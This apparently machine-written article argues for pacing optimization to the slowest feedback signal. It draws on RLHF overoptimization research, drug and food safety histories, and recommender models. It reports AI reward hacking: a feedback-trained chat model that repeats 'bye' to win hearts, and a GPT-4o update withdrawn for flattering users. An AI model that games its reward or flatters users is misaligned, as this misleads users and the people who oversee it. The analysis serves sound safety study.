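# Pacing optimization to the slowest feedback signal when some harms appear late

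## The problem of fast approval and late harm

Pacing optimization to the slowest feedback signal means limiting how fast an optimizer makes changes, so that people can notice and correct the harms that take longest to appear before much damage builds up. An optimizer here is any process that repeatedly changes something to raise a score, such as a training procedure that makes a chatbot's answers more popular, software that ranks videos, or a manager with a spreadsheet.

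The manager of a staff cafeteria changes the menu every week based on what sold. The sales figures arrive the same day, but the menu's effect on customers' health takes far longer to appear. Thorndike, Gelsomin and colleagues (2019), in *Calories Purchased by Hospital Employees After Implementation of a Cafeteria Traffic Light–Labeling*, studied a real cafeteria at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and used a body-weight model to estimate how changes in calories affect weight. In that model, a permanent change of 24 kilocalories a day eventually shifts a person's weight by about 1 kg. Half of that shift happens within a year and 95% within three years, by which time the manager has changed the menu 156 times.

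A *feedback signal* is any measurement that someone uses to judge or adjust what an optimizer does. Sales are one, and so are the customers' weights, if someone records them. Sales are also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the manager wants, which is presumably for customers to eat well and stay healthy.

The *detection delay* is the time from the first exposure to a harm until someone can recognise it, trace its cause and act. It can be much longer than the harm takes to develop. The Boston hospital put traffic-light labels on its food in 2010 and logged purchases at the till, but nobody could analyse the calories until 2016, when a new database matched the items sold to their calorie content. The finding, a 6.2% fall in calories per purchase over two years, came out in 2019. A harmful effect would have taken just as long to find.

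A *pace limit* is a cap on how far an optimizer or a release may move within one detection delay. Suppose that rich dishes sell best, so that the average meal grows by 5 kcal a week, and that the manager will accept at most 1 kg of unseen weight gain per customer. With a detection delay of three years, the pace limit is 24 kcal per three years. The menu uses that up in five weeks. (The 5 kcal and the 1 kg are invented, and the sum assumes customers who eat there daily and do not eat less elsewhere.)

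People compensate elsewhere, or something else intervenes, which is one reason to measure the slow outcome as well as calculate it. *Automated Behavioral Workplace Intervention to Prevent Weight Gain and Improve Diet* (Thorndike, McCurley and colleagues, 2021) randomized 602 employees at one hospital. Half received emails about their own purchases, comparisons with colleagues and small payments for buying healthier food. Within a year, the share of the healthiest items in their purchases had risen 7.3 percentage points more than in the control group. Their weight change differed from the control group's by only 0.2 kg (confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0), and there was still no clear difference after two years, so purchase data alone would have made the programme look successful.

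### How approval trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a chatbot in roughly the position of that menu. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes a pipeline that begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. From there it works like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which one is better.
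2. Engineers fit a *reward model* to many such choices. This is a second model that gives any answer a score, and the fitting adjusts the scores until they reproduce people's choices as well as possible.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The Bradley–Terry formula is the usual way to convert scores into choice probabilities. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, a person prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

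The third step is fast because no person takes part in it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chat model at Meta for on the order of 10,000 training steps in one to two days, or one every nine to seventeen seconds. AI can also speed up the first step. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes methods in which a language model supplies the comparisons at much lower cost, but also passes on any biases it has. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and others reward answers that a program can check.

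The comparisons traditionally come from hired raters, who rank outputs by stated criteria, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes. A hired rater sees the alternatives together and judges each set, while a user sees one answer, has no guidelines, and usually leaves no feedback. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's assistant received a heart. Hearts also clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship, and users often gave them as a way of saying goodbye. So thumbs and hearts come from the product's actual users, but they are sparse, and the people who leave them are not a random sample.

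Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples of messages with and without hearts, then trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight the reward model's score had relative to helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with heavy weight received 28% more. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of the heavily weighted version's responses, against 0.72% at baseline, and sometimes turn after turn, because messages containing it had been twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart in the training data. The heavily weighted version's helpfulness score also fell by 16%. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs data as often useful, although such data was part of the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April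 2025 because it flattered users.

Raters and users both judge an answer when they read it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that such a judgment can mislead when the consequences come later, or when the person can only find out whether the advice was good by following it. Han and colleagues looked for a link between early feedback and a slower signal. Users with a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active on days 8 to 14. That is a correlation over two weeks, and coming back is only a proxy for being better off. They also warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, are much harder to model.

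Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, learned from behaviour long before chatbots did. The system logs what it showed each person and whether they clicked, scrolled past or watched for forty seconds. A model fitted to these logs predicts the chance of a click, or the expected watch time, for every item the system could show next, and the system puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. It then logs how people respond to the new list, and the cycle repeats. Platforms eventually recognised that clicks and views often diverge from people's longer-term interests. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), most platforms responded by optimizing for retention or sustained engagement, which are slower signals but still measure use of the platform.

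### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. His own version, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who know more normally get higher marks, but with enough at stake some students will cheat, and then marks rise while knowledge does not.

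Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and two of them explain most of what happens with reward models. The milder one is noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, then choosing the highest proxy values also selects for lucky errors, and the result disappoints. It need not do worse than that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with normally distributed noise the goal keeps rising with the proxy, only by a fraction: half as much if the noise varies as widely as the goal. For the goal to fall, something else has to go wrong, typically that optimization leaves the region in which the proxy was accurate. Where longer answers have always been better answers, a reward model can pick up a taste for length and apply it to answers far longer than anyone wants. (The remaining two mechanisms are interventions that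 break the causal link between measure and goal, and other agents who game the measure for their own ends.)

*Overoptimization* is pushing a proxy past the point where further gains in it lower what people really want. To measure it Gao and colleagues needed a true score at every stage of training, and human labels in that quantity cost too much. So they let a large reward model play the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from most of the labels, and a language model then trained against a proxy while the researchers tracked the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the curve

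R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from where it began. Here α reflects how much the proxy helps early on and β how badly it fails later. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. Beyond it, more training typically buys a better proxy score and a worse real one.

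How often this happens depends on the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues paired true rewards with imperfect ones in thousands of small simulated environments and saw the true reward drop in 19.3% of experiments. Because the pairs were random, the figure is weak evidence about any particular product, but it shows that a drop is common and far from inevitable.

*Mild optimization* methods deliberately stop short of maximizing the proxy. Examples are early stopping, quantilizers (which choose at random among the better options), and a cap on drift from a trusted starting model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this cap as a central remedy in RLHF.

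### What delay adds

Gao and colleagues could check the gold score at any point in a run. A firm with a live product has no such score for harms that take a year to develop. A manager who sees an error at once can take a dish added on Monday off the menu the following week, after one step, but a manager who sees it only after three years has already taken 156 steps. At 5 kcal a week, the average meal has by then grown by 780 kcal, which is more than the 565 kcal in the average Boston purchase before the labels.

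An optimizer's overshoot grows in proportion to the delay because the same proxy rewards steps in the same direction each week. If the weekly changes were random, they would mostly cancel, and 156 of them would add up to a drift of about twelve steps.

Delay also makes it harder to tell which of the 156 changes made over three years caused a harm. Denton and colleagues raise this problem for chatbots, whose users are subject to many other influences in the meantime. They add that evidence of slow effects usually appears after a model has been developed and rarely informs the objectives or data used to shape the next one. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, describes how the same difficulty affects training. When the outcome is distant, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training drifts towards whatever signal is dense and available.

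Better ratings would not obviously help. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out a separate source of overoptimization, the mismatch between what labellers choose and what people intend. Late harm is part of this mismatch, because a reward model could predict momentary approval perfectly and still favour answers that people would come to regret. Denton and colleagues call the general problem *alignment myopia*. They cite, among other work, a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Their paper is a survey that also makes an argument, and many of the harms it describes are only possibilities. But delay is worth worrying about if even one or two of them are real, serious and slow to appear.

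### Distance, speed and frequency of checking

People easily confuse how far an optimizer has moved in total, how fast it is moving, and how often anyone checks on it. Each has its own controls, and a safeguard on one can leave the others unrestricted.

Most research on overoptimization concerns how far training moves a model from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a model's "divergence budget", its permitted KL divergence from the starting model, should be. They prove in a simplified setting, and confirm in experiments with language models, that it should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Such a budget doesn't limit speed, so a lab could use all of it in an afternoon or spread it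 over a year. And if each new version gets a fresh budget, measured from the previous version, the total divergence has no cap. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks.

Engineers can also control speed, though they mostly use these controls for other reasons. Proximal policy optimization, the training algorithm in Gao and colleagues' experiments, implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the model, which limits how much the model changes with each update. In their runs without an explicit penalty on total divergence, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. This makes d per day a reasonable first measure of a model's speed.

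Checking more often helps when the check can detect the problem. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of dividing a total distance d into k rounds and fitting a new reward model to fresh human feedback before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by β d log k. They expect this to break down when the rounds become very short. The result also assumes that the feedback reflects the current model. If a harm takes a year to appear, ten rounds of ratings in one month will all miss it. In the cafeteria, weighing customers every Friday instead of once a year shortens the wait between measurements, but not the years their bodies take to respond.

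An optimizer moving at speed v with a detection delay D covers a distance v × D before anyone can act on its first changes. Pacing requires keeping that distance below a limit L. For the cafeteria, with a limit of 24 kcal and a delay of 156 weeks, the permitted speed is about 0.15 kcal a week, a thirtieth of the speed that following the sales figures would produce. The manager can comply by slowing down, or can look for an earlier sign of weight gain to shorten D.

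There is no established method called pacing, but several fields study parts of the design question it raises. Control engineers study feedback loops with delays, and drug regulators have to decide how long to watch a medicine before more people take it. Economics may come closest to addressing the whole question. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who restrains the growth of a technology while learning whether it is harmful. In this model, learning alone can justify going slowly, and time to develop remedies, such as new laws or safety research, is a further reason. The best policy in the model is a limit that adapts as evidence comes in. That limit applies to the scale of a technology, so it does not settle how fast a chatbot may change while its number of users stays the same.

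## Estimating how late a harm will show, from food and medicines

Choosing a safe speed requires estimating the detection delay before the harm occurs. Medicines and food are useful cases for learning how to do this, because doctors, historians and courts have reconstructed the dates of several failures in detail.

### The four parts of the delay

Detection delay is the sum of four parts, each starting where the previous one ends:

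1. *Onset* is the time an exposure takes to produce harm in a body or mind.
2. *Accumulation* is the further time until there are enough cases for somebody to notice something odd.
3. *Tracing* is the time from then until somebody ties the cases to their cause firmly enough to convince others.
4. *Action* is the time until whoever is in charge withdraws or changes the product.

Accumulation is the easiest to calculate. If N people start using a product each month and it harms a fraction p of them, N × p cases appear each month once the onset time has passed, so collecting k cases takes k / (N × p) months. With 10,000 new users a month and a harm to 1 in 10,000, ten cases take ten months. That assumes every case is reported. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate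 that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. If only one case in ten is reported, collecting ten reports takes 100 months, or more than eight years.

A bigger release shortens the accumulation period but not the onset period. With ten times as many users, the ten cases accumulate in a tenth of the time, but ten times as many people use the product during the onset period, before any harm is visible.

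Tracing and action are harder to estimate, and the best guide is what happened in similar cases. The boundaries between the parts are partly a matter of judgment, because people usually start looking for a cause before they have all the cases they need.

### Thalidomide

The sedative thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957. It worked quickly, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations.

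Thalidomide damages an embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after conception, so the harm usually came to light at birth, after an onset time of some eight months. Kennedy (2016), in *Thalidomide*, notes that the epidemic began seven to eight months after the drug's launch in each country. In Canada, for example, sales started in April 1961 and cases began in December.

Cases took longer to accumulate, from roughly mid-1958 until 1960. The first known victim was born without ears in 1956, before the launch. The baby's father worked for the manufacturer, Grünenthal, and had taken free samples home to his wife. But a single case was little evidence, and use of the drug grew only gradually. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reports that two German doctors described a new type of malformation in 1960, and that people in many places noticed an increase the following year.

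Tracing the cause then took about a year. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, named thalidomide as the likely cause in November 1961, and William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to the *Lancet* with the same suspicion a month later. It helped that the malformation had been extremely rare and now affected 0.17% of Hamburg newborns, while other malformations had not increased, and that most of the mothers turned out to have taken the drug in early pregnancy. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany that same November, so acting on the suspicion took weeks at most.

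Tracing the malformations to the drug could have taken much longer under a stricter standard of proof. Time reported that when Grünenthal's executives stood trial seven years later, Lenz showed a graph in which malformations followed the drug's sales by eight months. The defence replied that statistics cannot prove a cause, and that no link could be established until someone knew how the drug acted in the body. In 2015, Vargesson still described that mechanism as unclear.

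Cases kept appearing after the drug was withdrawn because the last affected babies had not yet been born. Germany had 1,515 cases in 1961 and another 927 in 1962, and the numbers fell sharply only after July or August 1962. An estimate of the damage from a slow harm should therefore include one more onset period after the date of action.

The United States mostly avoided the birth defects because Frances Kelsey, the physician who handled the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withheld approval. Adults taking it had developed nerve damage, and she worried about what the drug might do in pregnancy. This earlier side effect gave her a reason for caution before the birth defects were known.

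### DES

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. They usually saw a healthy baby within the year, but most of those pregnancies would have gone well without the drug. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter…* (Fillion and Torny, 2021) dates its use in the United States from 1941. In November 1971, thirty years later, the FDA warned against giving it to pregnant women.

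Onset accounts for most of that delay. The best-known harm was a rare vaginal cancer, clear cell adenocarcinoma, in the daughters of women who had taken DES. It peaks between the ages of 17 and 21, according to *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma* (Hong and Ding, 2025). If 19 is the typical age, the earliest exposed daughters would have fallen ill around 1960. Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist, published the first cluster ten years later, in April 1970. His patients were aged 15 to 22, and one Boston hospital had treated them between 1966 and 1969. Most of those ten years were also onset, because doctors did not prescribe DES widely until the late 1940s, so very few of the exposed daughters were old enough to be at risk in 1960.

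Tracing the cancer to DES took only a year. Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) compared eight young women with the cancer to 32 without it who were born at about the same time. Seven of the eight mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the 32 had. This cancer was otherwise very rare at that age, so even eight cases were convincing. The FDA acted about seven months after the paper was published.

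France acted five or six years later than the United States, on the same evidence. When Herbst presented the findings in France in 1972, most of the leading gynaecologists present refused to believe that their own patients were at risk. One Paris obstetrician, Janine Henry-Suchet, wrote to the members of the national college proposing that they examine exposed daughters, and got three replies. French drug monitoring had grown out of poison centres and focused mainly on acute effects. The authorities acted only after a French girl developed the cancer. They removed miscarriage from the approved uses in 1976 and added pregnancy as a contraindication in 1977.

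There were also reasons to stop prescribing DES much earlier. *Are the Effects of DES Over?* (Zamora-León, 2021) points out that DES had caused tumours in mice in studies going back to the late 1930s. In 1953, a randomized trial found that the drug did not prevent miscarriage. A product with no benefit can be withdrawn without waiting for proof of harm, but doctors went on prescribing DES for 18 more years.

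### Rofecoxib

Merck launched rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, in May 1999 and withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. More than 80 million people had taken it. The total delay was five years and four months, most of it spent tracing the harm to the drug.

The onset time is still unsettled. In UK medical records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a higher risk only in patients who had taken the drug continuously for more than three months. In the trial that ended the drug's sales, the excess risk appeared after 18 months of treatment. Yet a pooled analysis of earlier trials, tabulated in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, gave a relative risk of 2.33 in trials of up to six months and 2.17 in longer ones, which suggests that the harm started early. All of these trials had too few heart attacks to fix the timing precisely, but three months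 is a reasonable guess.

By the end of 2000, there had been enough heart attacks to detect the higher risk on rofecoxib. According to rheuma-online's summary, *Hinterher ist man immer klüger*, the pooled analysis in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) covered 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients by then, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times the risk in the control groups.

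People disagreed about the cause. A large trial in 2000 had found more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, an older painkiller. That could mean that rofecoxib was harmful or that naproxen protected the heart, and the second explanation prevailed. It was plausible because the trial had no placebo group, and in Jüni and colleagues' placebo comparisons the relative risk of a heart attack was 1.04. The confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, which is compatible with both no harm and a tripling of the risk.

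HealthDay reported on a later analysis that pooled 30 of Merck's own placebo-controlled trials and counted deaths and blood-clot events as well as heart attacks. With data available by December 2000, the rate of these events on rofecoxib was 2.18 times the placebo rate. It was 35% higher than on placebo with data up to June 2001, 39% higher by April 2002 and 43% higher by September 2004. The first estimate was clearly unreliable, but the rate was higher on rofecoxib at each of these dates.

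A label warning followed in 2002. A trial finally settled the question by giving 2,587 patients either rofecoxib or a placebo to see whether the drug prevented bowel polyps (Baron, Sandler and colleagues, 2008, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*). Merck withdrew the drug soon after seeing the heart results, which the FDA had not required it to do, according to the agency's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). Tracing the harm had taken about 45 of the 64 months.

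The harm was hard to spot because heart attacks are common. The patients in the UK study who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure were 74 years old on average, and a doctor who sees a 74-year-old with a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, looked at the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. Its first report of rofecoxib as the suspected cause of a heart attack arrived in late 2003. The number of such reports crossed the usual statistical alarm threshold in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market.

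Medical records might have revealed the harm sooner. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with their use in earlier three-month periods, so that lasting differences between people, such as smoking habits, largely cancel out. This method would have shown the harm two years after launch, while a more conventional comparison between patients who had an event and similar patients who did not would have taken three years. The two-year figure is probably optimistic, because the method exaggerates risk while a drug's use is rising, as it usually is just after launch, and because the researchers already knew which drug and which harm to look for.

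Moslemzadeh and colleagues also estimated that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes, by applying the bowel-polyp trial's excess of 16 per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. This is probably much too high, because many people took the drug for only weeks, but even a tenth of it would be 130,000.

### Trans fats and ultra-processed food

Food has even faster feedback than medicine. A person knows at the first bite whether a biscuit tastes good, and the manufacturer has sales figures within weeks. In 1911, Procter & Gamble began selling Crisco, a cooking fat made from partially hydrogenated vegetable oil. Such fats were cheap, kept well and made good pastry, but they also contained trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease.

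The key evidence came about eighty years later. Mensink and Katan (1990) fed 59 healthy adults three diets for three weeks each and found that trans fats raised LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, and lowered HDL cholesterol, which is associated with less heart disease. Cholesterol is only a proxy for heart disease, but Willett, Stampfer and colleagues (1993) looked at the disease itself. They followed about 85,000 American nurses for eight years, and those who ate the most trans fat had 50% more coronary heart disease than those who ate the least.

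The ban took another 25 years. The FDA required trans fats on food labels from 2006, decided in 2015 that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe", and barred manufacturers from most uses of them in June 2018, 107 years after Crisco was introduced. Even if heart disease takes twenty years to develop, the first likely victims came some sixty years before the nurses' study. Heart disease was the leading cause of death in the United States during that time, so there were many cases, but as with rofecoxib, the extra ones looked like all the others.

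Ultra-processed foods, such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and reconstituted meats, are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives. People had been eating more of them and gaining weight for decades, but so much else had changed that nobody could say whether one caused the other. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) answered part of the question in four weeks. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and a minimally processed one for two weeks, in random order. The researchers matched the meals they offered for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and let people eat as much as they liked. People ate about 500 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the minimally processed one.

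The participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so a taste test would have missed the difference in how much they ate. The experiment was fast because it measured food intake, which changes within days, and because each person tried both diets with little else changing. It could not show what happens over years. Under the body-weight model from the cafeteria study, an extra 500 kcal a day would lead to a weight gain of about 21 kg, but two weeks of data are too little to support that estimate.

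Regulators are still working out their response. In July 2025 the FDA and the US Department of Agriculture asked the public for information to help write a federal definition of ultra-processed food. California enacted its own definition that October. The state's schools must begin phasing out the products of most concern by July 2029 and stop selling them by July 2035, sixteen years after Hall and colleagues' trial.

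Removing an additive can take even longer. The FDA barred the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because high doses caused tumours in rats, but it did not revoke the dye's approval for food until January 2025, and it gave manufacturers two years to comply. The delay may have harmed nobody, since the agency does not think the dye causes cancer in people through the same mechanism as in rats.

### What a clean trial can rule out

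When a trial finds no cases of a harm, the *rule of three* gives a quick estimate of how common the harm could still be. If a harm affects a fraction p of people, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after no cases in n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore cannot rule out a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 people harmed if a million used the product.

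DES shows how demanding this is. A case report on the cancer, *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, puts the risk at about 1 in 750 exposed daughters. Researchers would have needed to follow about 2,250 daughters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The 1953 trial gave DES to about 840 women, who would have had roughly 420 daughters. Even if researchers had followed every daughter into adulthood, they would more likely than not have seen no cases.

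A trial that ends before a late harm's onset gives no information about that harm, however many people it enrolls. A million exposed daughters followed to the age of five would have shown no sign of this cancer.

The rule also assumes that the harm has no other cause. When it does, one case doesn't show what caused it, and researchers need a comparison group and many more people. Suppose that 1% of patients have a heart attack each year anyway and a drug raises this to 1.2%, which is 2 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients. If the extra harm were as distinctive as the DES cancer, 1,500 people would probably be enough to see a case. Detecting the extra heart attacks among the ordinary ones in a one-year trial, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 43,000 people in each of two groups.

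### How long new drugs take to show problems

For a product with no close precedent, the general record of new drugs is a starting point. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US label) and official safety communications. It found 123 such events, only three of them withdrawals, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%).

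Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. A quarter of the first events came within 2.5 years and another quarter came after more than six, so a year on the market without an event is weak evidence of safety. These times are measured from approval to an official response, so they include all four parts of the delay but exclude any exposure during trials. They also leave out the slowest harms, since a drug like DES, with a thirty-year delay, would have counted as safe.

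Late discoveries are what one would expect from the way companies test drugs. MDedge, reporting on the study, notes that most of the main trials behind FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, 1,000 patients without a case still leave room for a harm to 3 in 1,000, and the six months leave out anything slower. (Longer trials have a cost too, since patients wait for drugs that work.)

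Some groups of drugs had higher rates of safety events than others. The rate was nearly four times as high for psychiatric drugs and about twice as high for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest, perhaps because easy cases go through quickly. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, with a median of 2.2 years to the first action. The 69% is not comparable with Downing and colleagues' 32% because it includes milder label changes.

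### Putting an estimate together

Suppose a company launches a new sweetener, and toxicologists worry about a rare kidney disease that would take two years to develop. (All the figures are invented.) The sweetener gains 50,000 regular users a month, the disease would strike 1 in 20,000 of them, and doctors would recognise and report one case in four. Reports then arrive at 0.625 a month, and if it takes 20 of them to attract attention, accumulating them takes 32 months. We assume a year for tracing, because the disease is unusual, and two years for a regulator to act. With the two years the disease takes to develop, the total is 92 months, or nearly eight years.

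That is slower than at least three quarters of the first safety events in Downing and colleagues' sample, so the assumptions are worth rechecking. The estimate may still be right, because sweeteners lack the prescription records that drugs have. Getting doctors to report every case would cut 24 months from the delay without exposing anyone else, whereas doubling the number of users would cut 16 months and expose twice as many people. If the disease were common, the year allowed for tracing would be the least believable part of the estimate.

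| Case | Fast signal | Late harm | Total delay | Longest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, Germany | Sleep and relief from nausea, within hours | Malformed children | About 4 years (1957–1961) | Accumulation |
| DES, United States | A healthy baby, within months | Cancer in daughters | 30 years (1941–1971) | Onset |
| Rofecoxib | Pain relief, within hours | Heart attacks and strokes | 5 years 4 months (1999–2004) | Tracing |
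| Trans fats, United States | Taste at once, sales within weeks | Heart disease | 107 years (1911–2018) | Tracing |
| Ultra-processed food | Taste at once, sales within weeks | Overeating and weight gain | Decades, and not over | Tracing, so far |

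## Measuring slow effects in recommender systems

A company that runs a recommender system can measure delayed effects as they happen, whereas doctors and historians worked out the delays in food and medicine years after the event. The company can run A/B tests, in which it shows different versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what staff from seven large platforms know about such tests. The tests that platforms use to decide whether to launch a new feature typically run for one to two weeks. Platforms also keep some users, called *holdback groups*, on the old version for longer, typically 6 to 12 months, so that slow effects have time to appear.

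Most of these tests measure use, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. Two weeks may be too short to show how use will change, and use may be a poor measure of what people get out of the product. Running the test for longer would not fix the second problem.

### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of how what people consume can differ from what they value. It introduces the model with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after the guests empty it. Refilling the bowl would probably be right if it had held salad, but the guests may have kept eating the chips without really wanting to, and may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

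In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app. After that, it gets a say about leaving only when the latest item has failed to hook the impulsive self. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *p*, or "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one automatically.
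- *q*, or "span", is the chance after each item that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item for as long as the deliberate self wants more.
- *W* is what the user could have got from doing something else in the time one item takes.

The user first consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average that they do want, and gains v − W from each. Then they have had enough, but impulse keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs them W. So the expected session length T and the expected value S are

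T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. Here is what happens with v = 3 and W = 1:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.67 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will stand | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |

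In both of the middle rows, sessions are twice as long, but the user gets twice as much value in one and half as much in the other. An engineer who sees only session lengths can't tell the two cases apart. If the engineer keeps making the content more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until p passes 0.8, when everybody quits at once. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the longest sessions always occur where the user gets no net value.

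Engagement is still a sound guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. Suppose that p never exceeds α and that the value of an item always lies within β of some typical value v₀. Then a platform that maximizes engagement costs its users at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where T is the session length at the users' own best point. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 2, that is at most 0.56, which is tolerable if the best point is worth about 4. The condition about equal value is there because a platform can also lengthen sessions without any appeal to impulse, for example by offering a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

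Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to find out which situation it is in. It can ask people after a session whether they were happy with it, and check whether the answers get worse as sessions get longer. It can insert breaks, which give the deliberate self a chance to leave. If many people leave, they were probably staying on impulse. It can also count how many people come, as well as how long they stay, since longer sessions among fewer users are a bad sign.

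This model has no delay, because its users know what a visit is worth and stop coming as soon as it is worth too little. It also leaves out habits. Real people take a while to learn that a product has got better or worse, and several companies have measured how long this takes.

### How long use takes to settle

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied whether people learn to ignore the ads on its search page. An ordinary A/B test can't easily answer this, however long it runs, because it measures two effects together. People who see more ads click differently partly because there are more ads to click on and partly because their attitude to ads has changed, and the second effect is much smaller.

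Google's researchers dealt with this by showing both groups the same ads after the test, which usually lasted about three months. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned during the test. To measure this learning before the test ended, they added another group that also got the new version, but drew its members afresh each day from people who normally saw the old one. Each day, this group saw the same ads as the group that had the new version throughout, but had no history with them.

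After each of ten changes, people's willingness to click drifted towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate. Google responded by changing its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and revenue. This is Google's own account, and other products may differ. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of ads raised the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%.

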